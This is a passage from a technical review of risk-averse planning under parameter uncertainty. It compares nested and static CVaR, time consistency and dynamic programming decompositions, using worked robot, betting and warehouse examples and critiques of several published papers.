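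Iancu and colleagues illustrate the inconsistency of non-rectangular sets with a process that moves up or down twice. The probability of moving up is either 0.4 at both steps or 0.6 at both steps. The cost is 100 if the two moves differ and zero otherwise. At the start, both probabilities give an expected cost of

2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 100 = 48

The worse probability is 0.4 after an upward move and 0.6 after a downward move, which makes the expected cost 60 in either case. Someone who judges by the worse probability would therefore prefer the process to a certain cost of 50 at the start, but prefer the certain cost after either move.

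Making the set rectangular means adding a distribution in which the probability is 0.4 after an upward move and 0.6 after a downward one. This raises the initial risk to 60 and removes the inconsistency. But if the moves are tosses of a coin whose unknown bias is fixed, like θ, the designer knows that the added possibility is false, because the bias can't depend on how the coin last landed.

### Putting the posterior into Bellman's equation

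Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, apply the construction to an agent that learns an unknown parameter θ. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s and observes a random outcome ξ whose distribution depends on θ. It pays a cost C(s, a, ξ), moves to a new state s′ and updates its posterior from b to b′. The lowest nested risk satisfies

V_t(s, b) = min over a of ρ_b{ E_θ( C(s, a, ξ) + V_{t+1}(s′, b′) ) }

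E_θ is the average over ξ for one value of θ. The risk measure ρ_b then compares these averages across the values of θ, weighted by the posterior. If ρ is CVaR at level α, the equation becomes

V_t(s, b) = min over a and u of { u + Σ b(θ) max(E_θ(C + V_{t+1}) − u, 0) / (1 − α) }

where u is the threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. The agent is risk-averse only about its ignorance of θ, since ordinary noise enters as an average. Lin and colleagues minimise a cost and don't discuss safety constraints, but C can be the loss from violations.

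For example, suppose a robot has to take a load across a floor that has a 10% probability of being slippery. On a slippery floor, each crossing has a 50% chance of a slip, and on a dry floor the robot never slips. The robot first crosses empty, when a slip does no harm. It can then cross with the load, when a slip costs 1, or leave the load behind at a cost of 0.3. The level is 0.9. The calculation starts with the second crossing:

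| Result of the empty crossing | Probability that the floor is slippery | CVaR of crossing with the load | Cost of leaving the load | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 100% | 0.5 | 0.3 | Leave it |
| No slip | 5.3% | 0.26 | 0.3 | Cross |

A slip proves that the floor is slippery, so the expected loss from crossing is 0.5. If there is no slip, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, that the floor is slippery. Slippery floors then make up just over half of the worst 10%, and the average loss over that 10% is 0.26.

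The next step, back at the start, is to average the later risk over the two results of the empty crossing, separately for each kind of floor. On a slippery floor, the results are equally likely, so the expected later risk is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.28. On a dry floor it is 0.26. Slippery floors are the entire worst 10%, so the nested risk at the start is 0.28. If the robot solves the problem again after the empty crossing, it will reach the same choices as in the table.

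### Approximating the value, and two experiments

The posterior can take a continuum of values, so the exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Lin and colleagues adapt the α-function technique from partially observed problems (the name is unrelated to the level α). An α-function gives a plan's cost under each value of θ. In the ordinary problem, the plan's expected cost is the average of these costs under the posterior, and the optimal cost is the lowest expected cost of any plan.

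Nested CVaR has a similar representation, but the lists now depend on the thresholds and the posterior, and the number of candidates grows rapidly with each step back. With five actions and two possible outcomes, there are 5 candidates at the last step, 5 × 5² = 125 at the step before, and 5 × 125² = 78,125 at the step before that. The approximation uses one threshold per step, regardless of state and posterior, keeps one α-function per action, and then improves the thresholds by gradient descent.

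Lin and colleagues state that the approximate value is an upper bound on the exact nested risk, but a designer should be careful about relying on this. The approximation picks the best continuation separately for each θ, as if the agent would know θ by then, which can make the value too low when the best action depends on θ. Lin and colleagues compared eleven priors for the first problem below and found that the gap between the approximate and exact values ranged from 0 to 33%.

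That problem concerns a gambler who bets 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 units in each of six rounds. A win pays twice the stake. The winning probability is one of six values between 0.1 and 0.9, and the gambler starts with ten past results. In the second problem, a warehouse manager with room for 15 units reorders stock over six periods. Demand averages about 12 units per period, but the manager has only ten past observations to estimate it from. Each unsold unit costs 4 and each unit of unmet demand costs 6.

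Lin and colleagues generated 100 independent data sets for each problem and evaluated the resulting plans under the true θ. The variances below measure how much performance differed between data sets.

| Method | Gain at 45% chance of winning (variance) | Gain at 55% (variance) | Warehouse cost (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested CVaR, level 0.4, exact | 8.82 (9.92) | 17.83 (8.24) | 81.63 (5.15) |
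| Nested CVaR, level 0.4, approximate | 8.26 (11.42) | 17.16 (6.50) | 83.55 (12.82) |
| Plan for the most likely θ | 6.30 (26.46) | 17.95 (34.22) | 84.44 (54.17) |
| Nested worst case | 2.38 (7.02) | 4.25 (4.49) | 83.25 (3.46) |
| Static worst case | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 99.77 (0) |

A gambler who knew θ would always bet 5, for an expected gain of 10.5 or 19.5, so nested CVaR achieves most of the possible gain. The approximation took 5 seconds instead of 66 for the betting problem, and under 4 minutes instead of 49 for the warehouse problem.

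The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of nesting. In 40 of the 100 data sets with a 45% chance of winning, the most likely θ was so low that the gambler who relied on it never bet. The nested gambler also began by not betting, but started after learning from the results of later rounds. An agent that learned in the same way but minimised expected cost might have done as well, and the table doesn't include one. With 100 past results instead of ten, the plan for the most likely θ earned slightly more than exact nested CVaR, 9.45 against 9.26.

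The gambler also sees the result of every round, including those without a bet, whereas the agent with the gripper could learn about higher levels only by trying them.

The row for the nested worst case is odd. An agent that used the exact posterior and considered only the worst θ would never bet, since no finite series of results can rule out a winning probability of 0.1. The exact method rounds the posterior to a grid with steps of 0.1, which can remove unlikely values of θ altogether, and this probably explains the result. A safety planner that rounded this way would sometimes ignore possibilities that a worst-case limit should cover.

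### One θ, or a new one at each stage

Lin and colleagues argue that a plan's nested risk is never lower than its static risk. Their inequality is correct for the static objective they write down, but after the first stage that objective averages the later cost over θ again, using the updated posterior, instead of keeping θ fixed.

In the floor example, this means that a robot on a slippery floor that happens not to slip has a later expected loss of only 0.026, because the updated posterior considers the floor almost certainly dry. The static risk calculated in this way is 0.16, which is indeed below the nested risk of 0.28. But the floor stays slippery. If θ is the same for both crossings, the expected loss of the plan on a slippery floor is

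0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4

On a dry floor it is zero. The static CVaR is therefore 0.4, which is higher than the nested risk. A designer who minimised static CVaR would have the robot leave the load behind in every case, which carries a risk of 0.3, so nesting makes the robot less cautious here.

They also conclude that static objectives always lead to a higher expected total cost. This does not follow from the inequality, which compares two risk measures for one plan rather than the expected total costs of two plans.

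Nesting can also exaggerate the risk, as it does in the sensor example. Suppose θ is dangerous with probability 5%, and a dangerous θ always produces a bad reading and then a violation. A safe θ produces a bad reading 21% of the time, so the total probability of a bad reading is 25%. The CVaR is again 1 after a bad reading and 0 after a good one, so in Lin and colleagues' formulation the expected later risk is 1 if θ is dangerous and 0.21 if it is safe. The worst 10% is half dangerous and half safe, so the nested risk is 0.61.

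The static CVaR is 0.5. The additional 0.11 comes entirely from episodes in which θ is safe but produces a bad reading. The calculation uses a safe θ to generate the reading and a dangerous one to compute the resulting loss. Applying CVaR to the reading as well, instead of averaging over it, exaggerates the chance of a bad reading too and raises the risk to 1.

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) makes this switching explicit by writing the nested objective with a separate parameter for every step, θ_1, θ_2 and so on, all drawn independently from one posterior. The agent plans as though this posterior will not change, then collects data, updates the posterior and plans again. Bellman's equation holds within each plan, but each update creates a new problem with a different posterior, so the time consistency of the nested measure doesn't extend to the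 agent's successive plans.

### How the pessimism compounds

CVaR at level α can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 1/(1 − α), so an agent that applies it at n steps in a row can multiply the probability of a path by up to (1/(1 − α))^n. At level 0.9, three steps can multiply it by 1,000, so the agent can treat a sequence of three events that each have a 10% chance as certain.

Compounding occurs even at mild levels. *Risk-averse risk-constrained optimal control* (Sopasakis, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2019) gives an example with four independent disturbances. A loss of 100 occurs only if all four take a value that has a 20% chance each time, so its probability is 0.16%. At level 0.2, which averages the worst 80% of outcomes, the static CVaR is 0.2 and the nested CVaR is 0.39. The nested value is higher because nesting raises each 20% probability to 25%, which raises the probability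 of the loss to 0.25⁴, or about 0.39%.

Sopasakis and colleagues present this as an advantage. If the true probability is 25% at every step and the designer has misjudged it, the probability of the loss is 0.39%. The static measure doesn't cover this error, because it can raise the probability of the loss only to 0.2%. The argument also applies to a fixed θ when the designer doubts the model, because the same mistake then recurs at each step and its effects multiply. It is weaker when the posterior already represents the uncertainty about θ correctly.

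Wang and Zhou calculate how much pessimism remains as data accumulate. They consider an agent that maximises reward and has independent uncertainty about what happens in each state. For large samples, nested CVaR lowers the value of a state, on average, by an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so four times as much data halves the reduction. At level 0.9, each future step adds about 1.75 standard errors of the estimated next value to the reduction, before discounting.

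These contributions add up because nested CVaR treats the errors in all states as unfavorable at once, so they can't cancel. If the agent visits 100 states equally often, with errors of similar size, then for a single fixed θ, overestimates in some states would partly cancel underestimates in others. A static CVaR would therefore lower the value only about a tenth as much as nested CVaR would.

Ruszczyński and Zhang use a milder one-step measure for learning from samples. A single observed transition generally doesn't give an unbiased estimate of risk, because risk isn't an average over outcomes. Their method therefore draws a small batch of N possible next states and uses the worst one, or a mixture of the worst and the average. The expected result over many batches is a coherent measure. If each batch has two states and the method uses the worse one, the sensor example has a static risk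 of 0.0975 and a nested risk of 0.1575, so nesting increases the risk by 62% instead of doubling it.

The compounding still affects Ruszczyński and Zhang's bound on the total excess risk during learning. Taking the worst of N draws can multiply a probability by at most N, and the bound contains the factor N^{H−1}, where H is the number of stages. For two draws and ten stages, this factor is 512. They tested the method on an assignment problem and a short bandit problem (a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs). The method needs several draws from the same state and action, which a simulator can provide, but a robot that has just damaged a shelf can't go back and repeat the action.

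### A nested limit can be too loose

Despite compounding, a nested limit is not a safe substitute for a static one, because nested CVaR can be lower than static CVaR. Suppose a reading has a 5% chance of making a violation certain, and otherwise leaves a violation probability of 5%. The overall probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%, so static CVaR at level 0.9 is 0.975. The CVaR after the reading is 1 if a violation is certain and 0.5 otherwise. The worst 10% of readings consists of the 5% with a CVaR of 1 and another 5% with a CVaR of 0.5, so the nested CVaR is only 0.75.

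Nesting lowers the risk here because the first-stage calculation can't separate violations from harmless episodes. After the more common reading, it uses a single risk value of 0.5, which already combines the two. The static measure counts nearly all of the violations and hardly any harmless episodes. With a CVaR limit of 0.8, this plan would pass under the nested measure but fail under the static one.

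Nesting also weakens the safety guarantee. Enwerem and colleagues show that a static CVaR limit of zero at level 0.9 on the distance past the boundary keeps the robot safe with a probability of at least 90%. With CVaR nested over two steps, the later risk is at most zero with a probability of at least 90%, and in those cases the robot is safe with a probability of at least 90%, so the combined guarantee is only 81%. Over ten steps, it falls to 35%. A designer can place the limit on the nested measure itself, as Chow and Pavone do with a threshold that the agent carries from step to step, but this differs from the original requirement.

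Iancu and colleagues examine when a nested measure bounds a static one. One coherent measure is at least as high as another for every loss exactly when its set of distributions contains the other's. Replacing one of the nested steps with an ordinary expectation always gives a lower bound on static risk, and using the worst case at the last step gives an upper bound. The table shows both bounds at level 0.9 for the sensor example, the 5% example above and the earlier camera example with distances of 10 mm and 1 mm.

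| Measure | Sensor | 5% reading | Camera (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the later expected loss | 0.2 | 0.525 | −0.9 |
| Expected later CVaR | 0.25 | 0.525 | 0 |
| CVaR at both steps | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Static CVaR | 0.5 | 0.975 | 2.25 |
| CVaR of the later worst case | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The order of the two steps matters for the upper bound. Calculating CVaR for each reading and then taking the maximum does not guarantee one. In the camera example, both later CVaRs are zero, so their maximum is zero, which is below the static value of 2.25.

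The tightest coherent, time-consistent upper bound comes from the smallest rectangular set that contains all of the static measure's distributions. For CVaR, Iancu and colleagues report that this bound applies CVaR at stricter levels as the episode goes on. Static CVaR can make a reading almost impossible if the other readings can take up the probability, and the cap of 10 on reweighting then hardly restricts the relative probabilities of the outcomes that follow that reading. The rectangular set also allows those relative probabilities when the reading has its full weight, which is why the later levels are stricter.

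As a result, if no reading has a probability above 90%, the tightest bound at level 0.9 is the CVaR of the later worst case. This bound is 1 in the sensor example, twice the static risk, and 10 instead of 2.25 in the camera example. In the 5% example, the common reading has a probability of 95%, and its weight can't fall below 50% because the other reading's weight can rise only from 5% to 50%. The later level is therefore about 0.947 instead of 1, which gives a risk of 0.95 after the common reading. The nested bound is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975, which equals the static value.

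The upper bound can be extremely conservative. If a reading has a 10% chance of occurring and a violation has a 1% chance after that reading, the static CVaR is 0.01, but the bound is 1. Enforcing this bound would ensure time consistency and satisfy the original limit, but might leave no useful plan.

One can also use a lower bound and tighten the limit. Iancu and colleagues look for the smallest factor that makes the scaled lower bound at least as large as the static risk for every non-negative loss. Computing this factor is NP-hard in general, though CVaR has simpler formulas for two periods. With two periods, the best lower bounds approximate static CVaR more closely than the best upper bounds do, but the lower bounds are considerably harder to compute over more periods.

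At level 0.9, a factor of 10 is always enough for the expected later CVaR, because static CVaR can't exceed ten times the expected loss. A designer with a limit of 0.5 could require the expected later CVaR to be at most 0.05. This would guarantee that any accepted plan meets the original limit, but it would reject the plan in the sensor example, which has an expected later CVaR of 0.25 and meets the original limit exactly. A factor calculated for the particular problem could be smaller. Banks use a similar correction under the Basel rules that Iancu and colleagues cite. They calculate the loss they have a 1% chance of exceeding over ten days, then multiply it by 3 to set their minimum capital.

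## Keeping the original risk measure by remembering the risk already used

A nested measure keeps an agent's later choices consistent with its earlier ones, but only by replacing the static measure the designer chose. The alternative is to keep the static measure and have the agent track, in addition to its physical state and posterior, a number for how much loss it has already incurred or how much risk it may still take.

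### Fixing the threshold first

An agent that minimises CVaR, in the form that Rockafellar and Uryasev gave it, solves

min over plans, min over η of { η + E(max(C − η, 0)) / (1 − α) }

Both operations are minimisations, so the agent can do them in either order. It can fix the threshold η, find the plan with the lowest expected excess over it, and then try other values of η. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, credit this form of dynamic programming for CVaR to Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott (2011).

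Once η is fixed, the agent doesn't need its whole history of costs. It only needs the remainder m, which is η minus the cost so far. Let W_t(s, b, m) be the lowest expected final excess from state s with posterior b and remainder m. At the end of the episode W is max(−m, 0), and before that

W_t(s, b, m) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′, c | s, b, a) W_{t+1}(s′, b′, m − c)

where c is the cost of the step and b′ is the updated posterior. This is an ordinary expectation, so Bellman's principle holds. The rest of the plan remains optimal after every observation, provided that the agent keeps both η and the remainder.

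Chávez and Li reach the same result by penalising the agent at each step for the increase in its excess over η. These penalties sum to the final excess, so the problem becomes one with ordinary additive costs. They prove that the best policy never has to randomise and depends on past costs only through their total. They do not include a posterior, but one can add it to the state.

The remainder has to use the actual cost, whereas the running bound of Ho and colleagues deducts the cost expected when the agent acts. For example, a certain cost of 0.5 and an even chance of 0 or 1 have the same average, but only the gamble can exceed a threshold of 0.5. When the constraint is unknown, the agent may not be able to tell whether it has broken it, and then it needs a separate remainder for each candidate θ. If a robot has crossed a space without learning whether it was forbidden, its cost so far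 is 1 under some candidates and 0 under others.

### Two loads and a doubtful floor

Suppose a robot has to carry a load across a floor that has a 16% chance of being slippery. On a slippery floor, each crossing has a 50% chance of a slip, which breaks the load and costs 1. On a dry floor, the robot never slips. After the first crossing, it can carry a second load across or leave it behind at a cost of 0.6. The designer wants to minimize the CVaR at level 0.9 of the total cost.

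The first crossing has an 8% chance of a slip. A slip proves that the floor is slippery, so the second crossing would have a 50% chance of another. If there is no slip, the probability that the floor is slippery falls to 0.08/0.92, or 8.7%, and the second crossing has a 4.3% chance of a slip.

With η = 0.6, a slip brings the cost so far to 1 and the remainder to −0.4. The expected final excess is then 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 if the robot crosses again and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 if it leaves the second load, so it should cross. After a safe crossing, the remainder is still 0.6. Leaving the second load costs exactly 0.6 and causes no excess, while crossing has a 4.3% chance of exceeding the remainder by 0.4, so the robot should leave the load. The expected excess of this plan is 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072, which gives 0.6 + 0.072/0.1 = 1.32.

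| η | Best choice after a slip | Best choice after no slip | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross | Cross | 1.60 |
| 0.6 | Cross | Leave the load | 1.32 |
| 1 | Cross | Either | 1.40 |
| 1.6 | Leave the load | Either | 1.60 |

The minimum is at η = 0.6, so the lowest static CVaR is 1.32. Finding the right η can be harder in larger problems. Each plan has its own convex curve as η varies, and the agent searches along the curve formed by taking the lowest value at each η. This combined curve can have several local minima.

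At η = 1, after a safe crossing, crossing again and leaving the second load are tied because neither can push the total above 1. Similar ties can occur at the best η. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2023) shows that several policies can have the same optimal CVaR, and gives an algorithm for a known model that picks the one with the best expected value. Even with this tie-break, the best plan that minimises CVaR has an expected cost of 0.67, compared with 0.16 for crossing both times, because it leaves the second load behind in 92% of episodes.

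### Why the plan can look reckless

The robot carries the second load when it knows that the floor is slippery, and leaves it behind when a slip is unlikely. An observer who knows only the current posterior might apply CVaR at level 0.9 to the remaining costs. After a slip, the CVaR is 1 for carrying the load and 0.6 for leaving it. After a safe crossing, it is 0.43 for carrying the load and 0.6 for leaving it. The observer would therefore reverse both of the robot's decisions.

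| After a slip | After no slip | Static CVaR at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | Leave the load | 1.32 |
| Cross | Cross | 1.40 |
| Leave the load | Leave the load | 1.40 |
| Leave the load | Cross | 1.48 |

The observer's choices, in the last row, have the highest static CVaR of the four plans. Episodes with an early slip make up 8% of the total and belong to the worst 10% whatever the robot does next. Every further unit of loss in them counts in full, so an average loss of 0.5 is better than a certain loss of 0.6. After a safe crossing, only another 2 percentage points of episodes belong to the worst 10%, and the robot has to guard against these because they would be slips if it crossed again.

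In general, an agent whose cost has passed η minimises its expected further cost. It never prefers a gamble to a certain loss equal to the gamble's average, because the gamble's expected excess over η is at least as high. A chance constraint gives less protection. If the loss is 1 however many violations occur, violations after the first add nothing. A designer who expects the agent to keep working after a violation therefore needs a loss that grows with the damage.

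The posterior can also worsen before the agent has lost anything, as when a sensor detects a slippery floor. The remainder then stays the same, and the agent keeps using the η it chose when a slippery floor seemed unlikely. An agent that planned afresh would generally choose a higher η, because a high loss would now be more likely.

Remembering the past can lead to worse behaviour under other measures. Chow and Pavone give an example with a limit on the variance of the total cost. The first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. If the second stage always costs 10, the total is 10 or 20 and has a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the best available plan chooses a second stage that costs 20 whenever the first stage cost 0, so the total is always 20. The agent deliberately wastes 10 in that case to keep the variance down. An agent that minimises CVaR has no such incentive, because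 lowering the loss in some outcomes can never raise CVaR.

### Carrying a level that changes

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, add a different number to the state. They start from the decomposition of static CVaR into conditional CVaRs at changing levels, and let the agent carry the current level. It is convenient to write the equation in terms of the tail share y, which is 1 minus the level and starts at 0.1 for level 0.9:

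V(x, y) = min over a of { c(x, a) + γ max over w of Σ P(x′ | x, a) w(x′) V(x′, y w(x′)) }

The weights w(x′) come from the decomposition and are at most 1/y. A next state with a weight of 2 doubles the tail share.

On the floor, an early slip has a probability of 8% but makes up 80% of the best plan's worst outcomes, so its weight is 10. The tail share rises from 0.1 to 1, so the level falls to 0 and the robot minimises expected cost. After a safe crossing, the weight is 0.2/0.92, or about 0.22, and the level rises to 0.978. At that level, crossing has a CVaR of 1, so the robot leaves the load. The robot makes the same choices as under the threshold form.

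Chow and colleagues also interpret the weights as the moves of an adversary who distorts the probabilities at each step. The product of the distortions along any path can be at most 1/y for the starting value of y. At level 0.9, the adversary can make a path of any length at most 10 times as likely, so the distortions don't compound as they do in nested CVaR. The adversary has to save some of its budget to distort later steps.

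Researchers have considered tracking the total cost inefficient in practice because it adds a continuous variable to the state, according to Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. The tail share is also continuous, but it always lies between 0 and 1. Chow and colleagues computed V at selected values of y and interpolated between them, which let them plan paths on a grid with thousands of states. They claimed that one calculation would give the optimal policy for every starting level.

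### Where the changing level fails

Hau and colleagues prove that the claim of optimality is false, no matter how finely one divides the range of y. The decomposition gives the correct CVaR of a fixed plan, but an error arises when the agent uses it to choose a plan, because the algorithm swaps the order of a minimum and a maximum. CVaR takes the worst weights for a given plan, so the agent has to choose its plan first. The algorithm instead sets the weights first, then has the agent choose the best action for the resulting tail share.

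The difference appears in a small example where a sensor gives reading A or B with equal probability and the designer uses CVaR at level 0.5. After A, the robot can accept a sure loss of 4 or take a gamble with a 20% chance of losing 10. After B, it always loses 2. The table shows the weighted risk for different shares of the tail coming from A.

| Share of the tail from A | Certain loss | Gamble | Lower of the two |
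|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 100% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Highest value over all shares | 4 | 3.6 | 3 |

The gamble is better, with a static CVaR of 3.6 compared with 4 for the certain loss. For each share, the algorithm takes the lower of the two actions' values, and then it takes the highest of these results across all shares. This gives 3, which is lower than the risk of any plan. The two actions also tie at the share the algorithm selects, so it might choose the certain loss, which has a true risk of 4. With a limit of 3.5, the algorithm would report that the robot can meet the limit, although neither plan does.

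Such errors always underestimate the risk, because choosing the action after the weights can only help the agent. An algorithm that checks a safety limit this way can therefore approve an unsafe plan but cannot reject a safe one. Recomputing the static CVaR of the chosen plan would catch the mistake, since the decomposition works for a fixed plan.

The threshold form avoids the problem because it contains two minimisations. Hau and colleagues confirm that their finding doesn't affect methods that track the accumulated reward. They also give a correct decomposition for value at risk, the quantile of the loss at which the CVaR tail begins. This decomposition is relevant to chance constraints because the value at risk of the loss at level α is at most zero exactly when the loss is at most zero with probability at least α.

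*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an example in which the best plans for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with the same current level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there. The state and the current level are therefore not enough to determine the best action for every starting level, so the single policy that Chow and colleagues promised cannot exist in general.

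### When the model itself is uncertain

Rigter and colleagues extended the changing level to an agent with a posterior over models of its environment. They maximise the CVaR of the total reward. The adversary can now distort both the prior over models and the probabilities of random events within each model, with one budget for both.

In the floor example, the adversary's budget at level 0.9 is a factor of 10. It can multiply the probability of a slippery floor by 5, from 16% to 80%, and the chance of a slip on a slippery floor by 2, from 50% to 100%. If the robot then slips, the adversary has used its whole budget and can't distort the second crossing. The robot assesses that crossing at its true 50% risk, so it no longer gives up 0.6 to avoid it.

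The set of possible histories grows too quickly for an exact solution, so Rigter and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The tree alternates between the agent's actions, the adversary's distortions and random outcomes. The adversary can choose from a continuous range of distortions, so the algorithm starts with a few and gradually adds more, using a Gaussian process to predict which would hurt the agent most. The search ran 100,000 simulations before the agent's first action and 25,000 before each later one.

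They tested the method on two problems:

- **Betting.** The agent starts with 10 units and can bet 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 in each of six rounds, as far as its money allows. It doesn't know the probability of winning, which averages 10/11 under its prior. The reward is the money left at the end.
- **Driving.** A car has to reach a destination over four types of road with unknown distributions of travel time. It receives 80 for arriving and loses the time that it takes.

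Each method ran for 2,000 episodes, with the true model drawn from the prior for each episode. In each column of the table, the risk-averse methods optimised the CVaR shown, at level 0.97 (the worst 3%) or 0.8 (the worst 20%).

| Method | Betting, worst 3% | Betting, worst 20% | Driving, worst 3% | Driving, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search against the adversary | 9.98 | 20.09 | 23.51 | 27.76 |
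| Chow and colleagues' algorithm with the posterior | 10.00 | 20.77 | – | – |
| Chow and colleagues' algorithm with an average model | 0.00 | 19.33 | 20.65 | 20.42 |
| Policy gradient | 2.90 | 19.85 | 23.92 | 24.70 |
| Tree search for expected reward | 0.00 | 17.07 | 5.56 | 21.46 |

The driving problem was too large for Chow and colleagues' algorithm with the posterior. In the betting problem, that algorithm took 8,620 seconds to find its policy, while the tree search took 18 or 79 seconds per episode, depending on the level.

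Ignoring uncertainty about the model does the most harm at the strictest risk level. An agent that plans with the average model treats each round as a separate bet with good odds, so it underestimates the chance that the odds are bad throughout and it loses repeatedly. In the betting problem, this agent had nothing left in its worst 3% of episodes. The tree search almost always finished with the 10 units it started with. A first bet would lose with probability 1/11, or 9%, three times the 3% tail.

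Rigter and colleagues say that their method significantly outperforms the alternatives, but the evidence is uneven. Its advantage is clear for the worst 20% of outcomes in the driving problem. For the worst 20% in the betting problem, the four risk-averse methods are within about 1.5 points of each other, with standard errors of about 1. Policy gradient, which adjusts a policy step by step and can get stuck at a local optimum, did slightly better than their method for the worst 3% in the driving problem. Optimising for the worst 20% also lowered the average reward. The tree search averaged 47 in the betting problem and 38 in the driving problem, compared with 59 and 50 for the search that maximised expected reward.

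Hau and colleagues list this work among the papers whose optimality claims their result refutes. In the game, the agent knows the current tail share, so it can see how the adversary has used its budget and respond. A real agent lacks this information because the worst weights depend on its whole plan. The rewards in the table are still valid because they were measured in simulated episodes. But Rigter and colleagues call the tree search near-optimal in the betting problem by comparing it with Chow and colleagues' algorithm, which has the same flaw and may not have found the optimum either.

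The threshold form gives a sounder basis for the same problem, but the problem remains large. Chávez and Li calculate how many sampled transitions an agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy when it doesn't know the transition probabilities. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their general bound is proportional to the number of states, the fourth power of the number of steps, and the square of the steepest slope of the function the agent applies to total cost. For CVaR at level 0.9, this slope is 10, which makes the bound 100 times the one for expected cost.

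Rigter and colleagues say the scale of their method is also limited because the search has to compute the posterior at every tree node where a random outcome occurs, which rules out complicated priors. They suggest using neural networks to guide the search.

### Passing a limit from step to step

The methods so far minimise risk. A designer who sets a limit on risk wants the agent to do its task as well as possible within that limit. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, treat this problem by adding the risk-to-go r to the state, the limit still in force for the rest of the episode. At each step, the agent chooses an action u together with a limit r′(x′) for every state x′ that could come next:

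V_k(x, r) = min over u and r′ of { c(x, u) + Σ P(x′ | x, u) V_{k+1}(x′, r′(x′)) }

subject to d(x, u) + ρ(r′(x′)) ≤ r

Here c is the cost of the task, d is the loss that counts towards the limit, and ρ is a one-step risk measure. Each r′(x′) must also be at least the lowest risk any plan can achieve from x′. When the agent reaches the next state, it adopts the limit it chose for that state and continues. Chow and Pavone prove that this gives an optimal plan.

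They illustrate the method with a machine that either works or has failed. Maintenance costs money but makes the machine more likely to work at the next stage. The one-step risk measure is the mean loss plus a multiple of the average excess above that mean. Suppose the multiple is 0.5, a failure counts as a loss of 1, and the machine will work with probability 0.95 after maintenance and 0.8 without it. The risk is then 0.074 with maintenance and 0.28 without. No plan meets a limit below 0.074. The agent has to maintain the machine if the limit is at least 0.074 but below 0.28, and can save the money if the limit is higher. In either case, the limit it passes to the next stage is 0 if the machine works and 1 if it has failed.

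This method constrains a nested risk measure, because each step applies ρ to limits that bound the risk of later steps. When ρ is CVaR, the method therefore doesn't enforce the designer's original limit on static CVaR. The nested constraint can be stricter or looser than that limit, as with nested measures in general.

The choice of ρ determines how unequal the later limits can be. If ρ is the expectation, the rover in the cave can set later limits of 8 after a bad reading and 2 after a good one, since they average 5. If ρ is CVaR at level 0.9, the same pair has a risk of 8, because the bad reading has a probability of one half and so accounts for all of the worst 10% of outcomes. Under this CVaR, states with a combined probability of at least 10% cannot all receive limits above the current one.

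One can keep the original limit on static CVaR by combining the risk-to-go with a fixed threshold. The requirement that the CVaR of the total loss be at most d holds exactly when there is some η for which

E(max(C − η, 0)) ≤ (1 − α)(d − η)

For a fixed η, this is an ordinary limit on expected cost, so the agent can carry its physical state, its posterior, the remainder and a risk-to-go, with the expectation as ρ. In the earlier sensor example, a plan with a static CVaR of 0.5 has a 20% chance of a violation after a bad reading and none after a good one. With a static limit of 0.5 and η = 0, the agent can limit the expected loss to 0.2 after a bad reading and 0 after a good one. Weighted by the probabilities of the readings, these limits average to the permitted 0.05. The plan would exceed the same limit under nested CVaR, because the CVaR after the bad reading is 1.

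This combination preserves the original measure but, like any limit on expected cost, permits high risk after particular readings. It also requires more computation. Chow and Pavone point out that choosing a limit for every possible next state can be a large problem and is not convex in general. They assume that the agent observes its state and leave partial observation to future work. For an agent learning θ, the state would have to include the posterior, and the agent would choose a limit for every observation it might make.

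### Consistency with a standard built for the plan

An agent that remembers η and its past costs never has a reason to abandon its plan, although the plan can fail if it is reassessed later with the original measure. The plan is therefore consistent with some later standard, which for CVaR can be another CVaR at a different level, as in the option-hedging example of Marzban, Delage and Li.

Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, show how to construct a suitable standard for almost any plan. They start with a law-invariant risk measure, which need not be convex. For each alternative to the given plan, they consider every set of outcomes in which the plan costs no more than the alternative, and measure the alternative's extra cost on each set. The new conditional risk measure is the highest of these values. The given plan then has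 a risk of zero at every step, and no alternative has a negative risk.

This kind of consistency is weak because either choice in the last decision on the slippery floor can be made optimal by selecting which cases to count. Under the static plan, the robot carries the second load after a slip. The construction justifies this by counting only the 50% of cases in which the robot would not slip again, where crossing has a cost of 0 and leaving the load has a cost of 0.6. But counting only the cases in which the robot would slip justifies leaving the load in the same way, since crossing then has a cost of 1, which is 0.4 more than leaving.

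Shapiro and Li acknowledge that their measures depend on the given plan and are not law-invariant. They also require that no alternative be uniformly better, and apply this requirement to each step's cost separately. A plan that has a higher cost at one step in every outcome, in order to avoid a larger loss later, can fail this requirement even if it is the best plan overall.

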